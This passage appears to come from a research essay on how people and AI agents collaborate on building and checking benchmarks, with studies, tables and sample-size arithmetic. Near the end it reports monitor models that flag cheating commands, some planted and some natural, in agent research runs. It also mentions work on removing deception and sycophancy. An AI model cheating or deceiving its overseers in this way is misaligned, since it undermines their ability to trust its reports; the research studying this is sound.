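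In another test, outside annotators labelled 106 attempts, then read the new grader's reasoning and could revise their verdicts. They changed 16.6% of them, nearly always from success to failure. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the solver had set the right filters, but had missed a cheaper car that is visible in the screenshots of the results. That change corrected a real error, but some of the other changes may not be corrections, because people tend to defer to confident explanations.

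### Reproducing papers with and without an agent

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. The best agents now score close to 100%. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a small experiment on how much an agent helps people with the same kind of work. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They did 25 sessions alone and 25 with an agent running GPT-5.4, in random order and with a three-hour limit.

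Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as joint sessions. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the sessions without the agent hit the time limit and none of the joint ones did. This is good evidence that people work faster with the agent than alone.

The experiment mostly compares an agent with a person, so it doesn't show that pairs beat agents. In 19 of the 25 joint sessions, the person started the agent and it did everything else. The prompt told the agent to work independently and to ask for help only after two or three failed attempts to get past an obstacle.

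Measuring what the person added would have required sessions in which nobody was available to help. The other six sessions don't show whether the agent would have finished alone. In one, the agent made major errors until the person redirected it, and it might well have failed without help. In another, it wasted a lot of time, then proposed a different approach and needed only the person's approval, so without a supervisor it might have gone ahead anyway. Human help could therefore have been necessary to finish the work in anywhere from zero to six of these sessions.

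People might also have contributed in ways the study couldn't detect. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers for these papers, so they measured time rather than correctness. If a person caught a wrong result at the end of a session, that would have counted only as extra minutes.

### Human direction for research agents

Few experiments test human feedback to agents that do research. The most relevant is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the alignment study from the previous section. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train models out of faults such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best of their methods outperformed the ideas of the human group, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The agents did no better when they started from human ideas, so the paper suggests that current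 agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

The comparison favors the agents, because each person submitted a single idea while the agents were judged by their best methods. The finding about starting ideas doesn't depend on that comparison, but it covers only one kind of help. In AutoBenchmark, giving only an aim also helped little, while detailed direction helped a lot. The agents in the alignment study could also use existing benchmarks to check whether a method worked, but an agent designing a benchmark has no such score for whether it is measuring the right thing.

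*PaperClaw* (2026) presents a system that writes research papers, either alone or with a person who corrects it at each stage. The same judge gave one paper from each condition an overall score of 7.0. Another paper written without help got 3.0 because the agent had stopped after a feasibility check and had no results. The researchers conclude that people mainly rescue the weakest runs. This may be true, but the papers were on different topics, and the comparison doesn't include a version of the stalled paper written with human help. The SilentTrain Bench experiment is better evidence for this conclusion because it compared the same stalled run with and without advice.

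An agent can also fail to ask for help it needs. *Position* (2026) reports a trial on ten research tasks in which an agent had a tool for asking its user questions. Every question received the same automatic reply telling the agent to continue, so the trial is about how agents ask and can't measure the value of a human answer.

An agent that works better alone may also be a worse partner for people. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from people who used coding agents for their own work, in a study with 15,000 users. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, yet users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven groups of tasks. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, and users can be satisfied with faulty code. Still, a team choosing an author agent to work with people shouldn't judge candidates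 only by how well they work alone.

| Study | Agent alone | Person alone | Both | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BenchAgents* | No | No | Yes | Size of the developers' edits |
| Rosset and colleagues | Yes, with the expert's code and principles | Yes | Yes, the agent after the expert | Agreement with human labels |
| Nadgir and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Time |
| *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* | Yes | Yes, one idea each | Yes, the agent starting from a human idea | Success at removing faults from models |
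| *PaperClaw* | Yes | No | Yes, on another topic | One judge's score |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | Yes | User ratings |

Of these studies, only the ones on graders and alignment compare people, agents and the two together, and their results differ on whether the combination helps.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

Older research on people and AI found the same split. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation.

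Pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of them was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The pair beat both by 0.46 when the person was better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two tasks in one of the experiments show why this might happen. When sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

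Pairs lost 0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks, where they produced something open-ended, such as a text or picture. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks is not (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). Designing a benchmark is closer to creative work, so this is mildly encouraging for pairs, though most of the AI in these experiments wasn't generative.

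The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly unfair to the pair. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the pair has to match that higher score.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect for studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer results don't suggest that this was the start of an improvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work by hand.

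Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, include a measurement of the AI alone. The CORE-Bench study, which also lacks one, is therefore typical of the field, and most published claims that working with AI helps are about augmentation.

How people and AI share the work may also matter. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. In AutoBenchmark, the person advises and the agent builds. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, too few for a conclusion. In the 2026 data, pairs that divided the labour did better against both standards. The studies of those pairs may have differed in other ways, so the division of labour should be tested in an experiment before it becomes a rule for designing pipelines.

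People in these studies also rarely had a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the papers behind the 2024 result and finds that participants in most experiments never learned whether their decisions had been right. Experiments that gave this feedback showed somewhat higher synergy. A benchmark developer who reads solver results between revisions gets the same kind of feedback, so the older averages may understate the synergy when a person directs a run partway through.

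### Partners or a temporary bottleneck

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) want laboratories to build AI that does research with people rather than AI that improves itself without them. They list benchmark creation as one shared activity, in which people and AI would agree on what a benchmark has to do, build it, study the results and refine it.

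Weston and Foerster expect research collaboration between people and AI to be faster because the two currently have different strengths. Past advances, such as the ImageNet picture collection and the AlexNet network trained on it, took researchers years of effort and many dead ends, and a capable AI partner could shorten the search. They also argue that models improve at whatever developers work on, so research collaboration could improve as coding did when laboratories targeted it. They consider collaboration safer, too, because a person who takes part at every step can change the direction of the work, while an autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal.

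The argument from speed shows that AI would help researchers, which few people dispute. Preferring human-AI pairs to autonomous agents for speed also requires believing in synergy, but Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. The argument from safety doesn't depend on who is faster. In *Import AI 437* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called co-improvement "a sensible goal which may be hard to achieve".

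Others expect that agents will eventually not need the human steps. David Silver and Richard Sutton, whose essay on an "era of experience" Weston and Foerster criticise, foresee agents that learn from their own actions and run their own experiments in fields such as medicine and materials science. They concede that people would then have fewer opportunities to intervene. The alignment study's suggestion that agents may not need guidance is a narrower version of this view, supported by an experiment. Speed is another argument for the view. If an agent completes a round of work in an hour and then waits two days for advice, most of the time is spent waiting, and that share grows as agents get faster.

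It matters whether people can write their contribution down once and leave, as they could with the SilentTrain Bench advice. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) takes this further with an agent that does research on four-legged robots and consults a stored record of one researcher's taste for each decision about direction. It argues that an agent can't use a score to decide which question to pursue next, and that agents without outside direction settle into small refinements of their current best result. On this view, research still needs human judgement, but a stored record can supply it without the person being present.

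In Rosset's experiment, the agent surpassed the expert only when it had the finished prompts as well as the principles, which is a reason not to expect too much from written rules.

Li and colleagues fall between the two camps. They expect the benefit of human direction to change as models get stronger, and offer AutoBenchmark as a way to track that change. But they say nobody yet knows how to delegate the decision about which problems are worth making difficult. Solver scores aren't enough to make that decision, because a benchmark on a trivial subject can be as hard as one on an important subject.

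The safety argument depends on people noticing the mistakes, which can be difficult. Bowkis, Buhl and Pfau (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training and selection remove the errors that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss. They add that agents' errors may not look like human ones, and that human judgement is systematically flawed on research tasks without clear criteria. They oppose hastily handing alignment research over to agents, but the same points limit what a human partner can guarantee. Rosset's annotators approved web searches that had gone wrong, because the steps looked methodical. A benchmark's answer key is much harder to check than the price of a car.

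## Measuring the human contribution as agents improve

AutoBenchmark currently can't reliably track how the value of human direction changes, because each new model would both write the benchmark and be the solver whose score counts.

### Muse Spark 1.1 and the models that followed

Muse Spark 1.1 was already behind the best models when Meta released it in July 2026. It scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026). In a September comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), Muse Spark 1.1 scored 53, Meta's newer Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 or 62 depending on the setting, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder have come out since.

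Zheng and colleagues found that how well a model answers questions is only loosely linked to how well it writes them, so a much stronger model might be only a slightly better author. Nobody appears to have repeated AutoBenchmark with a stronger author agent. The closest experiment is *AutoDataBench*, in which five agents wrote tasks for the same target model, but without human help.

In that experiment, Kimi K3 could run the target model on a draft task, see how often the model succeeded, and adjust the draft. Its score rose from 0.184 out of 1 with 45 minutes per task to 0.541 with 180 minutes, mainly because more of its tasks had the right difficulty. AutoBenchmark's author agent can't run the solvers while it works, which may be another reason it needed human direction.

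### When the scale moves

The Artificial Analysis scores also show that a scale can change during a comparison. The published scores of Muse Spark 1.1, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each rose by 2 points between July and September, although the models themselves had not changed. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer grading model, which changed most scores by less than a point but raised Muse Spark 1.2's by 2.7.

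A bigger change came after September, when Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 at its highest setting. A later page from Artificial Analysis lists it at 37, presumably because the index now contains harder tests. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave Muse Wonder's score as 44. Comparing this with Muse Spark 1.1's 51 from July would wrongly suggest that Muse Wonder was weaker.

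In AutoBenchmark, the scale would change with every new author agent. If a model gets better at both writing and solving tasks, its score on its own benchmarks can stay the same while the benchmarks get harder. The invented scores below illustrate this for two generations of a model. Each generation writes one benchmark alone and one with detailed direction, then attempts both. A frozen panel of solvers that never change and take no part in the revisions attempts all four benchmarks.

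| | Generation 1, alone | Generation 1, directed | Generation 2, alone | Generation 2, directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author agent's own score | 85 | 45 | 85 | 45 |
| Frozen panel's average | 75 | 40 | 50 | 30 |

The panel's scores show that the second generation's unaided benchmark is 25 points harder than the first's, and that the effect of human direction has shrunk from 35 points to 20. The author agent's own scores show neither change. By that measure, agents alone still write easy benchmarks, and human direction still lowers the score by 40 points.

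Differences in points are misleading when the panel scores close to zero, because the score has little room left to fall. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), reduce this problem. A fall in the panel's average from 10% to 5% is only 5 points, but it is 0.75 in log-odds, nearly as much as a fall from 50% to 30%. Measured in log-odds, the effect of direction falls from 1.50 to 0.85 between the two generations.

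Eventually the whole panel of solvers will fail almost everything, and researchers will have to add stronger ones. They can put old and new solvers on the same scale by running the new ones on the saved benchmarks from earlier generations.

*Design Creativity Bench* (2026), which tests how creatively models design user interfaces, already uses a frozen panel. Its fifteen original models set the scale, and the researchers have since placed eighteen more on it. They measure a new model's originality by comparing its designs only with the panel's, so adding a model never changes another model's score. They also keep the same prompts, judge and processing software. An AutoBenchmark panel would likewise need to keep its grader and time limits fixed. It should also consist of models whose weights researchers can store, because a company can withdraw or update a model it hosts.

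### Which groups to compare

Any test of whether people and agents work better together needs a group of people working alone, which has become difficult to arrange. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task as a human baseline, but let them use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The better of the two attempts beat the benchmark's own agent on most tasks, but this result is for people using an AI assistant. Banning assistants would give a group of people who really work alone, though fewer and fewer professionals work without AI. A study could include both groups and report them separately.

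The agent-alone group often includes human work. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) compares 37 tasks curated by experts with 47 from an automated pipeline. Nine agent set-ups averaged 1.88 out of 4 on the experts' tasks and 3.07 on the pipeline's. This fits AutoBenchmark's finding that agents write easier tests. But people had chosen the papers for the pipeline, an expert had reviewed its tasks, and the two sets covered different material, so the gap doesn't measure what the experts contributed.

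When people direct an agent, their specification and their choice of grounding material should vary separately. Li and colleagues changed both at once on Rebuttal Bench and Graveyard Bench. A two-by-two design has four groups, shown here with invented averages for a frozen panel:

| | Agent finds the material | People choose the material |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence aim | 75 | 70 |
| Full specification | 50 | 40 |

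Replacing the one-sentence aim with a full specification lowers the score by 25 points when the agent finds its own material and by 30 when people choose it, an average of 27.5. Having people choose the material lowers the score by 5 points with a one-sentence aim and by 10 with a full specification, an average of 7.5. A study that compared only the group with neither human contribution and the group with both would find a 35-point fall, but couldn't show how much of it came from each contribution. In this example, a team short of time should write the specification and let the agent find the material.

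*Buildrix* (2026) applies a similar idea to building engineering agents. It examines how clearly people state the request, whether the agent gets expert knowledge, and how engineers compare with agents, all on the same tasks. Its authors know of no benchmark in another field that combines the three.

Kimi K3 improved with more time, which suggests adding a fifth group in which the agent gets no human help but a larger computing budget. If this group does as well as the directed agent, a team could choose whichever is cheaper.

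### How many runs it takes

AutoBenchmark had one run per condition. The usual formula for the number of runs in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² ÷ δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. The other two values set the error rates. With z₁ = 1.96, a study has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. With z₂ = 0.84, it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

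If runs have a standard deviation of 12 points and the difference between groups is 10 points, n = 2 × 2.8² × 144 ÷ 100 ≈ 22.6, so each group needs 23 runs. Each AutoBenchmark run goes through ten versions, so the two groups together would need 460 versions, each with ten tasks.

The 12 points are an assumption, because nobody has published the variation between AutoBenchmark runs. Part of that variation can be estimated roughly from repeated solver runs. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, two models each attempted the 100 test cases three times, and their totals had standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.9 points. If chance affects each task independently, a ten-task benchmark would have a standard deviation about √10 times as large, or 6 to 9 points.

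If we take 9 points as the standard deviation from solver luck, it accounts for 81 of the assumed variance of 144, and differences between the benchmarks account for the other 63. Averaging four fresh attempts at every task on the finished benchmark reduces the 81 to about 20. The total variance is then about 83, so 13 runs per group are enough. The extra attempts probably cost much less than ten more full runs.

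Detecting a 40-point difference, such as the one on Rebuttal Bench, would take only about three runs per group, so a small study could repeat Li and colleagues' main result. But halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, and a 5-point difference would take 91 per group. If agents need people less and less, each later study will need more runs, and a small study that finds no difference will be weak evidence that people no longer help.

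Every run in the two-by-two design helps estimate both the effect of the specification and the effect of the material, so 12 runs in each of the four groups can detect a 10-point average effect of either. Testing whether the two reinforce each other requires many more runs, because detecting a 10-point difference between the effect of the material with a specification and its effect without one takes 46 runs per group, or 184 in all.

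### Outcomes other than difficulty

Blind expert ratings would help show which benchmarks are better, since even a well-run comparison of solver scores would show only which are harder. Experts would rate a mixture of tasks from all the groups without knowing who made them or how the solvers scored. They would judge whether each task measures what it is meant to measure, whether its answer key is right, and whether the result matters. The study should also compare how well each group's tasks separate stronger from weaker solvers in the frozen panel.

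Human control can improve an agent's average result while making some tasks worse. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compares levels of human control over a GPT-4.1 agent. When control rose from the second-highest level to the highest, 27 tasks that had failed succeeded, and 13 that had succeeded failed. Coding tasks clearly benefited, with 19 gained and 6 lost. For research tasks, the result was no better than chance, with 8 gained and 7 lost. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and with a newer one, people may turn fewer failures into successes while causing just as many new failures.

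Some benchmark faults become visible only after models improve. Nadgir and colleagues examined the records of strong agents on the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, the most difficult level of CORE-Bench. They found that 15 tasks had errors, such as a wrong answer key or no possible solution, and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. Weaker agents hadn't got far enough to run into most of these problems.

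The researchers also prepared tasks from other fields. They had 24 left after removing and editing tasks in a first review, and they removed another 5 after looking more closely at later failures. A fair comparison would therefore recheck every group's benchmark after about a year, with the same solvers and the same amount of reviewing. It should also allow for difficulty, because a shortcut can stay hidden longer in a benchmark that few solvers complete.

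Finally, the study should record expert hours so that their cost can be compared with the cost of using agents. In AutoDataBench, a usable task from Kimi K3 cost $11.88 with 45 minutes per attempt and $12.62 with 180 minutes. An hour of expert time at $150 therefore costs as much as about twelve more tasks, and has to add as much value as they would. These figures leave out the cost of running the target model, and the tasks were for training, so a benchmark team would have to calculate its own.

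### Checking tasks that nobody can solve yet

Expert ratings stop being reliable when tasks are too hard for the experts. Neither the reviewers nor the solvers can then confirm an answer by working it out. There are three main ways to address this problem.

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on particle physics problems whose answers are known by construction, as Ren and colleagues did for linear programming. Until then, checking an agent's analysis in this field had required extensive expert review. The agent gets a simulated dataset and up to seven and a half hours to write a program that measures, for example, the mass of the Higgs boson. The researchers then freeze the program and run it on hidden datasets with different true values. The real mass is about 125 GeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses), but in a hidden dataset it might be 115, so a program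 that returns the textbook value fails.

The program also has to state how uncertain its result is. The penalty on each dataset is

Δ = ln(σ ÷ σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1), with z = (x − t) ÷ σ,

where x is the reported value, σ its stated uncertainty, t the hidden true value, and σ_ref the uncertainty of an expert's analysis. Suppose the true mass is 115 and the expert's uncertainty is 1. A report of 116 ± 1 has a penalty of 0, 117 ± 1 has 1.5, and 125 ± 1 has 49.5. A program can't escape by being vague, because 125 ± 10 still costs 2.3.

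On average, Gemini 4 Argon reached 60% of the expert analyses' score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. In some sessions on one task, Gemini 4 Argon beat the expert analysis. The benchmark could measure this because it scores analyses against true values from the simulation. If the expert's results had been the answer key, a better analysis would have lost marks for disagreeing with them.

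The experts still have to decide what to simulate. Novák and colleagues vary the detector's behaviour in twelve ways. A program could handle all twelve but fail on a real detector with a fault nobody thought of.

For some problems, a weak checker can test a much stronger solver without knowing the answer in advance. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* gives the example of showing that two networks of points and lines have different structures. The checker secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the solver which one it was, so it never has to compare the structures itself. If the structures differ, a strong enough solver can always identify the network. If they are the same, the solver can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 23 times in a row is about one in eight million.

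The author agent in that project can also show that a hard task is solvable. It finds a special structure that makes the problem manageable, builds the task around it and hides it from the solvers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is given the structure and a reference solution, then has to finish the task within ten minutes. If it succeeds, the task can be done, but a solver might still be unable to discover the structure unaided.

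Graveyard Bench could ask models to predict the results of registered trials that haven't finished, instead of asking about past ideas that failed. Nobody would need to know the answers in advance, and no model could have memorised them. But the results take months or years, by which time newer models will have replaced the ones tested. The test would also need many predictions, because even a good forecaster is often wrong. Distinguishing a model that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time takes about 350 trials, if the models' mistakes are unrelated and the comparison's error rates are the same as before.

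A panel of experts can judge questions that have no built-in answer and no later outcome to check against, such as whether a rebuttal resolves a criticism. Adding experts helps only if each of them is right more often than not. When five experts judge a task and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time if each expert is right 70% of the time. If the task is so misleading that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. If all five learned the same mistaken rule, the panel is no better than one expert.

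For most benchmarks, I would construct the answers wherever possible and use a panel for the rest, after testing the panel with planted faults. If an organiser plants faults in 20 sound tasks and the panel notices 14, it detects about 70% of such faults. If it then finds 21 real faults, it has probably missed another 9, or more if real faults are harder to see than planted ones.

Elsewhere in their paper, Li and colleagues use planted faults to test models that look for cheating. They inserted cheating commands into records of otherwise honest research runs, so they knew what a monitor should find, and added 41 records of cheating that occurred naturally. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheating commands it found with the share of commands it flagged that were actually cheating. This evidence suggests that stronger models can't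 yet replace the other checks.

### Information and judgement

People give an author agent information, such as which archive contains suitable cases or which bugs every solver already recognizes. They also judge which abilities are worth measuring. Better agents may well find the information people now provide. A study can track this by giving each new agent a one-sentence description of the benchmark's aim and counting how many of the human expert's sources it finds without help.

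To measure judgement separately, a person should choose among options that the agent has already found. AutoBenchmark makes this easy because every submission compares at least three designs. The agent would pick the design in one group, and a person would pick it in the other without adding a comment. Choosing one of three options conveys at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, so any large difference between the groups would come from the quality of the choice. Blind raters would then compare the finished benchmarks.

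*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports a similar experiment on choosing training data. An agent searched for datasets, and a person decided which of them to use, within the same budget that the agents had. These are the scores after training for one of three small models, Qwen3-4B-Base:

| | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest agent's choice | 61.0 | 33.3 | 43.7 | 24.5 | 71.9 | 46.9 |
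| Person's choice | 72.5 | 25.9 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 66.0 | 46.5 |

The paper concludes that human involvement "remains crucial". For this model, though, the person's choices improved results in mathematics and finance but worsened them in the other three subjects, and the averages are almost equal. Whether those choices were good depends on what the model is for. An agent could make the same trade-off if someone told it which subjects matter most.

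Agents may also learn to predict people's judgements. A study could show experts pairs of benchmark proposals, ask which is more worth building, and have each new agent predict their choices. If two experts agree on 75% of the pairs, an agent that also agrees with each of them on 75% is as good a substitute as another expert. On the other 25%, one expert may be mistaken, or the two may want the benchmark for different purposes, in which case the people who will use it have to decide.
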